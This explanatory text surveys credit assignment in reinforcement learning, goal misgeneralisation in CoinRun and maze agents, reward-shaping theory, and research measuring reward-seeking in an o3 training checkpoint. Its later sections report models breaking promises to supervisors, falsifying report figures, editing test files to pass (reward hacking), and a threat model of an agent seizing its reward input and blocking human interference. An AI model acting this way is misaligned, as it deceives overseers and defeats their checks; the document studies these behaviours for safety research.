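An action that takes the agent from a state with a 25% chance of success to one with a 75% chance has a ratio of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Its advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so hindsight credit and the ordinary advantage use the same two values in this setting. GraphHCA merges eight attempts into one graph, estimates the chance of success at each state, and credits each action with the change in the logarithm of that chance. A good early move can therefore get positive credit even in an attempt that later fails.

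The table gives success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, the shopping site. Tan and colleagues published the March figures, and Zhu and colleagues published the September ones.

| Method | ALFWorld, March | WebShop, March | ALFWorld, September | WebShop, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 80.4% | 68.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
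| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | – | – | 96.9% | 82.4% |

On ALFWorld, the three methods that assign credit to single steps clearly beat GRPO in both papers. The WebShop results are less clear. HCAPO's 7.7-point lead over GRPO in March is smaller than the 9.3-point difference between the two GRPO results, and the September GRPO result is higher than HCAPO's. GraphHCA's lead over GiGPO is only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues took their comparison figures from earlier papers instead of running those methods themselves. Zhu and colleagues probably did the same for PPO and HCAPO, since those figures are identical.

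Both tasks are also short, at 5 to 20 turns according to the survey, compared with 20 to more than 100 for software engineering. Attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop can also return to identical states. GiGPO and GraphHCA rely on these repeated states, which would be rarer in a large software project.

### When uniform credit is enough

GRPO works for the same reason as REINFORCE. Over many answers, the updates for harmless phrases roughly cancel out, while those for useful steps add up. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, so a few decisive steps produce most of the signal.

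According to the survey, the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so ten times as many decisions need roughly ten times as many attempts for the same precision. Uniform credit is therefore adequate when a run has few decisive steps, attempts take little compute, the final result is easy to check, and the model already succeeds some of the time. School mathematics meets all four conditions. Long agent runs often don't meet the first two, and agents trained with uniform credit sometimes repeat the same action because training can't distinguish useful steps from redundant ones.

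The survey's own comparison gives limited support for the same conclusion. Methods with better credit assignment outperformed GRPO by an average of 8.5 points on agent tasks and 6.0 on reasoning tasks, but the comparison covers only 13 results from six methods with different base models.

An alternative to uniform credit also has to work better than uniform credit, and a poor critic may not. In Tan and colleagues' table, PPO with a critic slightly outperformed GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model, but with the 1.5-billion-parameter model it solved 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks, while GRPO solved 72.8%.

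### Where planning comes from

DeepSeek tested what uniform credit could produce by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero using GRPO, with 16 answers per question. The model had previously learned only to predict text. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple format. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning during this stage.

Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

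GRPO can teach this habit without identifying which check helped. Suppose half the answers to a question include a check, and 60% of those are right, compared with 40% of the others. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Tokens in answers with a check get an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.2, and those in the other answers get −0.2. The Sokoban agent learned to pace in much the same way, because the extra time for computation raised its return.

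The word counts are weaker evidence than they look, because longer answers have more room for every word, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became common. A model can also write "wait" without revising its approach. Written reasoning can meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning if the model proposes an approach, works out where it leads and uses the result to choose what to do. Showing that a model does this would require altering the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

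Anthropic's researchers ran an experiment of this kind on a model's internal activity in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and asked it to complete the couplet. Before the model began the second line, it contained representations of possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted one for "green", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The model had therefore selected the last word in advance, and that selection shaped the words before it. This meets two of Bush and colleagues' requirements, though it is less clear that the model compared the candidates by predicting their consequences.

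Training on text could teach this without any reward. The model learns to predict each next word, and backpropagation carries the error at a rhyme back to the network's computations at earlier words. Training can therefore strengthen computations at the end of one line that help predict the rhyme at the end of the next. This is credit assignment over time, but it calculates derivatives through a finished text instead of using trial and error. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after learning from text, so the experiment can't show which stage produced the planning.

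### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

DeepSeek gives much of the credit to pretraining, the initial training on text. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the base model had already seen a large amount of written reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could make the good ones more likely.

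Yue and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models solved more when both had many attempts. To see how, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. With 100 attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of solving each one. If training makes the model always solve the first problem and never the second, its score with one attempt rises from 5% to 50%, but it can solve only one of the two. On this view, reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and can even narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

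Later experiments found exceptions. In a project called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed in every attempt. Yuan and colleagues then designed a cleaner test, using invented string functions that the model couldn't have seen in its pretraining data. They first taught the model each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to solve longer combinations, but training it to imitate correct solutions did not.

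Zhang, Neubig and Yue helped to reconcile these results at the end of 2025 by using artificial reasoning problems to control both stages of training. Reinforcement learning extended what the model could do when the problems were slightly too hard for it and pretraining had taught the necessary parts. When problems were already easy, it mainly made success more reliable. This fits how GRPO works, because a group with no right answers gives no signal. Training therefore has to start with problems the model sometimes gets right, but it can build on those successes until the model solves problems it previously could not. The dispute is now mostly about how far this process can go and how much of the improvement in large commercial models comes from it.

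### Is credit assignment a bottleneck for AI?

In 2022 the neuroscientist Blake Richards argued that AI would remain limited because researchers hadn't solved long-term credit assignment. If an agent can't connect an outcome to a decision it made much earlier, it can't learn from experience how to carry out long projects, even if it handles short ones well.

Critics of this argument pointed out several ways around the problem. People or other AI systems can identify which actions were useful, so the learner doesn't have to infer this from the final result. Trainers can also supervise the reasoning itself. Or a model may learn to reason over long periods from predicting text. People don't learn long-term planning mainly by trial and error either, and can plan a ten-year career without first trying hundreds of careers.

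Richards's argument has failed as a forecast of where AI would stop. By late 2026, language models had become highly capable without a general solution to long-term credit assignment, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned competition mathematics with about the crudest credit assignment possible. Pretraining has been the most important way around the problem, because a model that already succeeds some of the time needs far less information from each reward. Step-by-step supervision has also helped, but it depends on a scorer that the model can't exploit, and an agent's intermediate steps are often hard to judge. For example, the value of a web search may depend on what it finds.

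A narrower version of the argument still holds. The results on ALFWorld suggest that an agent trained with uniform credit learns much less than it could, even in runs of at most about 20 turns. The methods that improve on uniform credit need many attempts at the same task, easy restarts or states that recur. A one-off, year-long project offers none of these, so an agent would have to rely on what it had learned elsewhere or on someone's judgement of its work along the way.

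## CoinRun and coloured-object mazes: one reward, several possible goals

CoinRun is a simple platform video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns the only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could handle unfamiliar levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to find out what a trained agent had learned to pursue.

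The CoinRun agents trained on many varied levels in which the coin, worth 10 points, always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin somewhere else, they still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that only runs right will still collect some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and then collected the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the small difference could come from the trained agent avoiding monsters and lava better. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept going right.

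Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin far less often in the tests, and larger percentages reduced the misses further.

These were the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They matter because they separate two kinds of failure. An agent that gets stuck in an unfamiliar level has lost its skill, whereas the CoinRun agents kept their skill and used it to go to the wrong place. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely it was that an agent's path came from pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, the probability was 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that had memorised a route and then got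 lost. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Their definition requires only that the agent's behaviour be consistent with pursuing a goal, not that the agent represent one internally.

### Why better credit assignment would not have helped

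Suppose the CoinRun agents had received the exact advantage of every action in every training level. A jump that clears an obstacle on the way to the coin would get positive credit, and a jump into an enemy would get negative credit. An agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the end of the level take the same actions until someone moves the coin, so they would get the same credit. None of the methods in the earlier sections could tell them apart, because they all assign credit to actions.

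The two goals compete only when backpropagation changes the parameters behind the credited actions. Imagine a very simple policy whose tendency to move right is

w₁ × (there is a coin to the right) + w₂ × (there is more level to the right)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. In training, both are true until the agent reaches the coin, so every update changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. If the network instead represents the second feature as 3 when it is true, w₂ grows three times as fast, and the second feature contributes nine times as much as the first to the tendency to move right. The training reward is equally high in both cases. When one statement is true and the other false, the agent's behaviour depends on the network and on chance.

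Langosco and colleagues expected networks to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that offer more frequent feedback. Moving right fits both descriptions. They also found that the actor and critic in a single agent can learn different wrong goals. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, with the highest just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was higher on the near side. The actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so the critic's values would have wrongly predicted what the agent did.

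### Different rewards, same best policy

In CoinRun, one reward fits several policies, but different rewards can also make the same policy best. Designers often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping, and they need to know that the additions won't change what the agent ends up doing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies which changes to a reward leave the best policy the same.

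The safe additions come from a potential, Φ, a function that gives each state a number and is zero at the end of the task. The new reward is

r′ = r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, each state's potential appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. The two cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state:

G′ = Σ γᵗ·[rₜ + γ·Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change where it starts, so the ranking of its policies stays the same. The same subtraction from any later state s lowers every action value there by Φ(s), so every advantage is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best.

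A 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm shows why the subtraction matters. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles because it gained reward while approaching the destination and lost nothing while moving away. With a potential and no discounting, the gains and losses around any closed loop add up to zero.

If Φ is the value function, the shaped reward becomes r + γ·v(s′) − v(s), which is the temporal-difference error, and the agent gets credit for a good action immediately. Shaping can therefore make credit assignment much easier, but it doesn't change what there is to learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from suitably different action values, so a potential is in effect a first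 guess at the values.

In a single, fixed environment, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which ones. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γ·Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and only for those. Ψ is the value function under the new reward. The condition keeps the best actions best but leaves everything else free. If turning left at a junction is worth 3 and turning right is worth 1, a new reward could make the right turn worth 2.9 or −100. Potential shaping would keep the difference at 2.

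An observer who sees only the best policy therefore learns little about the reward behind it. If the agent makes mistakes, and chooses bad actions less often the worse they are, its behaviour also shows how much worse they are. Even then, the observer can't detect potential shaping or tell how reward is divided among the possible next states. Suppose a door leads to a left or a right room with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either room, and another gives 2 on the left and 0 on the right. Both average 1, so they produce the same values and the same behaviour. If the door later leads only to the right, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

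Skalse and colleagues proved an extreme form of this problem. If an action has different effects in a new environment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the original action values and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The result requires rewards that can depend on the next state, but it also holds when the reward function is fitted to anything that can be calculated from action values, including policies.

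The two gaps need different remedies. Langosco and colleagues knew their reward function exactly and still got agents with the wrong goal, so a better reward wouldn't have helped. Someone trying to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour faces the other gap, and observing the agent more in the same environment won't close it. Both gaps can affect the same system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and that the agent can then generalise it wrongly.

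### When means become ends

An agent that solves the key-and-door task learns to value having the key, because value spreads back from a reward to the states before it. This becomes a problem if the agent keeps pursuing the key when it no longer leads to a reward.

Shah and colleagues produced a clear case in a grid where an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn nothing, but if a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the shield and the monster disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained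 on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern with keys and chests. Each chest needs a key, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to open a chest. In a test level with, say, six keys and three chests, three keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

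In both of these cases the reward was correct and the agent confused means with ends. The reward function itself can contain the same confusion, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, showed how little of it can be enough to ruin an agent's behaviour. Their example has three states:

- In the waiting state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
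- The means has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
- The end has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the waiting state.

Let ε = 0.1 and M = 25. A full round takes 12 steps on average, 10 of them spent waiting, and earns 25 − 1 = 24, or 2 per step. This is the best the agent can do. The worst is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

There is no discounting, so Marklund and colleagues measure value relative to this average. Set the value of the waiting state to 0. The end is worth 25 − 2 = 23, since the agent earns 25 but uses up a step that would normally earn 2. The means is worth −1 − 2 + 23 = 20. It is unpleasant in itself but valuable because of where it leads. Now suppose the designer's reward function is a mixture of the true reward and the value:

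r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·v

| State | True reward | Value | Mixture with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 20 | 3.2 |
| End | 25 | 23 | 24.6 |

Under the mixture, a full round earns (3.2 + 24.6)/12, or about 2.3 per step, while staying at the means earns 3.2 per step. An agent that maximises this reward will stay at the means forever, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. According to the exact condition in the extended version of the paper (2025), this happens here when β exceeds about 0.15. If the wait is ten times as long and M is 205, which keeps the best average at 2, a β of about 0.015 is enough. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed amount of mixing, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce this outcome.

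Potential shaping also builds value into the reward, but it adds changes in value instead of the value itself. An agent that stays at the means gets nothing from shaping, because the value doesn't change. Its reward is −1, which is 3 below the average of 2, so staying has an advantage of −3, while moving on has an advantage of 0. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but in their experiments agents did badly when the learned reward only approximated it.

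Rewards that mix in value are easy to create by accident. A designer may add a bonus for intermediate steps, as in a boat-racing game where the agent drove in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the lap. Learning a reward from human judgements can do the same. In the usual method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people may also consider where a clip leaves the agent. If they judge a clip by

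(sum of rewards in the clip) + (value of its last state)

and each pair of clips shows two different single steps from the same state, the rewards cancel and only the values of the last states differ. Marklund and colleagues proved that the algorithm then learns the value function as its reward, which corresponds to β = 1. Longer clips give a mixture.

The best real example is a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that it included the value of getting closer to the key. This fits the theory, but the evidence is a video of one agent. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for a three-state example, and they think their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real reward functions.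 They expect trouble where high-reward states are hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

### Predicting goals from training history

Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training to predict which goal it would learn. Each 8-by-8 maze contained an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The agent saw the maze as an image, earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

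They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a different red or black object for another 3 million steps. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents. Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts. The tests added one colour and two shapes that the agents had never pursued, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

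Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between two objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Under Elo, an agent that prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1 should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Excluding near ties, scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object it would prefer in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. This figure comes from a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It shows that each agent's preferences are consistent with one another, but predicting those preferences from training alone is a separate and harder task.

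Three patterns connected the preferences to training. The first was that shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in their own maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the particular images and network.

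Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had brought it any reward in the second stage.

Finally, an old goal could prevent a new one from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red grew stronger. Credit assignment could explain this. The agent already got most of the reward by going to red objects, so little error remained from which to learn about crosses. Some learning curves support this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, but sometimes didn't when the new object shared a feature that the agent already pursued. Psychologists see the same effect, called blocking, when an animal that already expects food after a light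 learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

Brown and Young built these patterns into a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the probability that the agent pursues it increases with this sum. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed target, V. If the features don't affect one another, the change in each feature's value is

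change = (V − object's present value) × (feature's salience) / (total salience of the object's features)

Salience measures how readily the network learns to value a feature. Brown and Young's fitted model has a target of about 1.43 and saliences of about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. Starting from zero, the simplified formula gives:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
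|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

All three patterns appear in the table. The cross outweighs red, the diamond keeps its value after the second stage, and earlier training on red reduces the value of the cross by more than half. In the full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another.

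The full model, which has 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents, predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded attempts in which the agent reached neither object. They measured both percentages on the same agents they used to fit the model. But the model's average error barely increased on training histories left out of the fitting, from 0.151 to 0.153, while random guessing gave 0.368. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance.

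A model that used only the last stage scored 77.3% instead of 87.7%, while one that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 87.1%. An agent's preferences therefore depended heavily on everything it had trained on, but much less on the order of training, except when the two goals shared a feature.

### How far varied training helps

The most direct remedy is to train the agent in some situations where the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. If some levels have a coin in the middle, an agent that runs past it gets no reward, so ordinary credit assignment can distinguish the two goals. Even 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels where the goals differ. The longer episodes in the monster experiment worked for the same reason.

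Training levels have to vary in a way that separates the possible goals. CoinRun's levels varied enough for agents to learn general skills, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Small variations in the right feature may not be enough either. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped gradually as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

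A designer also has to think of the substitute before testing for it. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but in a realistic task thousands of features may accompany success, and varying each one separately is impossible. Skalse and colleagues' results suggest that observing behaviour in several environments would reduce the ambiguity about rewards, but this too helps only with the differences those environments contain. Langosco and colleagues suggested changing which features the network learns easily, but choosing the right bias requires knowing which features matter.

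Predicting goals from training history could help by showing which substitute goals to look for. So far the evidence comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training and a single run of each. The objects have only two features, and the predictive model assumes that their values add up, so it couldn't represent a goal such as "red objects, but only when a door is open". Large language models go through many more stages of training, and their possible goals aren't limited to a short list of colours and shapes. A model that understands how it is trained could also do well in training by pursuing the reward itself, which wasn't possible for an agent that saw only a maze.

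## OpenAI's o3: whether training on reward produces pursuit of reward

Unlike the CoinRun agents, a language model is trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning, and it can often detect that its answer will be scored. It could do well in training by working out what the grader rewards and supplying that. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and they debated whether training would produce it years before anyone had a good way to measure it.

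In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward need not become an agent's goal. In a policy gradient update, the advantage only scales the change to the parameters. The agent doesn't have to observe or predict the reward, and training strengthens whatever computation led to the action. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may end up with a tendency to put rubbish in bins and no concept of reward. Training also reinforces only what the agent has done. If the robot has never tampered with its reward counter, training hasn't reinforced tampering, however much reward it would bring.

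Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in the same year, but about an agent that plans far ahead and chooses whatever it predicts will earn the most reward. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera passes that number to the agent as its reward. From what it has seen, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever number is in front of the camera. A capable agent can find out by holding up a piece of paper with a higher number on it. Once it learns that the camera's input determines its reward, its best plan is to control that input and stop people from interfering. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent loses little by running the experiment and has no strong initial bias towards caring about the box.

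Much of this disagreement is about how a trained agent chooses its actions. MuZero's search adds up predicted rewards, so the second argument could apply to a far more capable version of it. A network trained by policy gradient needn't predict reward. Even an agent that learns to predict reward can associate it with the wrong thing, as in CoinRun, where the critic assigned high value to the end wall.

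Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treated the question as a competition between patterns of thought. In their behavioral selection model (2025), training favours a pattern to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it reinforced, but the outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was before training. Reward-seeking could spread because it earns slightly more reward than honest effort, or lose because it started out much less likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that many other motivations would do equally well in training, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. For example, a model that aimed to pass every test and one that aimed to have its developers deploy it might behave identically until training ended.

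### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Some models reason openly about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (a copy saved towards the end of a training run) for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

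Prompts like this are an unreliable test, because a model may disbelieve them or recognise them as a test. In another case, a model sided with the user, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so. Counting how often models mention graders isn't enough either, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

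Højmark and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. To alter a belief, they trained the model further on synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though a certain fact were true. They used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each fact. The documents described what graders, users or other authorities prefer, but never how AI models respond, so the model couldn't copy a described behaviour.

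Teaching the model one preference at a time didn't work, because a change in its behaviour could have more than one explanation. If the documents say that a grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) to ordinary loops, and the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

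The researchers solved this by training two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns the reverse. Their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap as

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions)

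If the two copies use comprehensions in 90% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of about zero. If the documents only brought comprehensions to mind, both copies would use more of them and the gap wouldn't change much.

Percentages become a poor measure near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore mostly used log-odds:

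gap = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

With rates of 90% and 30%, this gap is 3.0. With 98% and 90%, it is 1.7, although the difference is only 8 points.

### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Four authorities make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 separately trained copies.

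Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairs that included the grader. It changed much less in the other three, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The researchers also found that the growth wasn't explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or recalling them more often because they reasoned for longer. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer programming exercises, perhaps because the model recalled the documents less often on those.

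A preference for double quotes is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues ran the same experiment on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without the tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

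| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour, perhaps because it had already assumed this. Learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the lying, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that its answers usually depend on passing tests and decided to make the promise and break it.

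In a second test, the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### Checks on models with known dispositions

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is trying to please, so these results can't show that the method works. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one copy to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps pointed to the right authority for all three copies. The copy trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions.

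On three other tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned further that way, and training had moved the copy towards users, but not quite far enough to reverse the preference. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing whether the model puts the grader or users first.

Redwood Research provided a tougher check with two models it had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests, gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files, which is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model can reward hack without seeking reward, since it could learn a narrow habit of marking hard tests to be skipped without having any beliefs about graders. But the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in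 gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. Before seeing these results, Redwood had also judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to reward hack more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

### What a gap reveals about goals

The o3 results are good evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, which is that reward shapes an agent without the agent ever caring about it. By the end of the run, the model's beliefs about the grader had a large effect on its behaviour, and this effect had grown during training. Turner's narrower claim still holds, because the policy gradient doesn't guarantee this outcome. The early checkpoint had also been through reinforcement learning, but its behaviour depended much less on its beliefs about the grader.

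A large gap doesn't show that a model values reward for its own sake. The gap would be the same if the model pleased graders because it expected this to protect some other aim, for example by preventing developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both cases in their definition. The tests are also far from the situation that worried Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, since a model that writes the code a grader likes hasn't tried to take control of the grader.

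Part of the gap may also have a more innocent explanation. The documents describe a grader that OpenAI built and leaders whose stated wishes differ from what it rewards. A model could reasonably infer that what a company rewards is better evidence of what it wants than what its executives say. Such a model would choose what the grader rewards because it was trying to serve its developers. This explanation fits the honesty results less well, at least in the transcript where the model described its own plan as deception.

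A goal, unlike a habit, should direct behaviour across many situations. The evidence here comes from fairly short coding tasks and a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall what it learned from the documents. Test results may not carry over to ordinary use either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed, and they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. If they had behaved well only to impress evaluators, they should have respected warnings more often in the tests, although the difference may depend on what each model thought the test was for.

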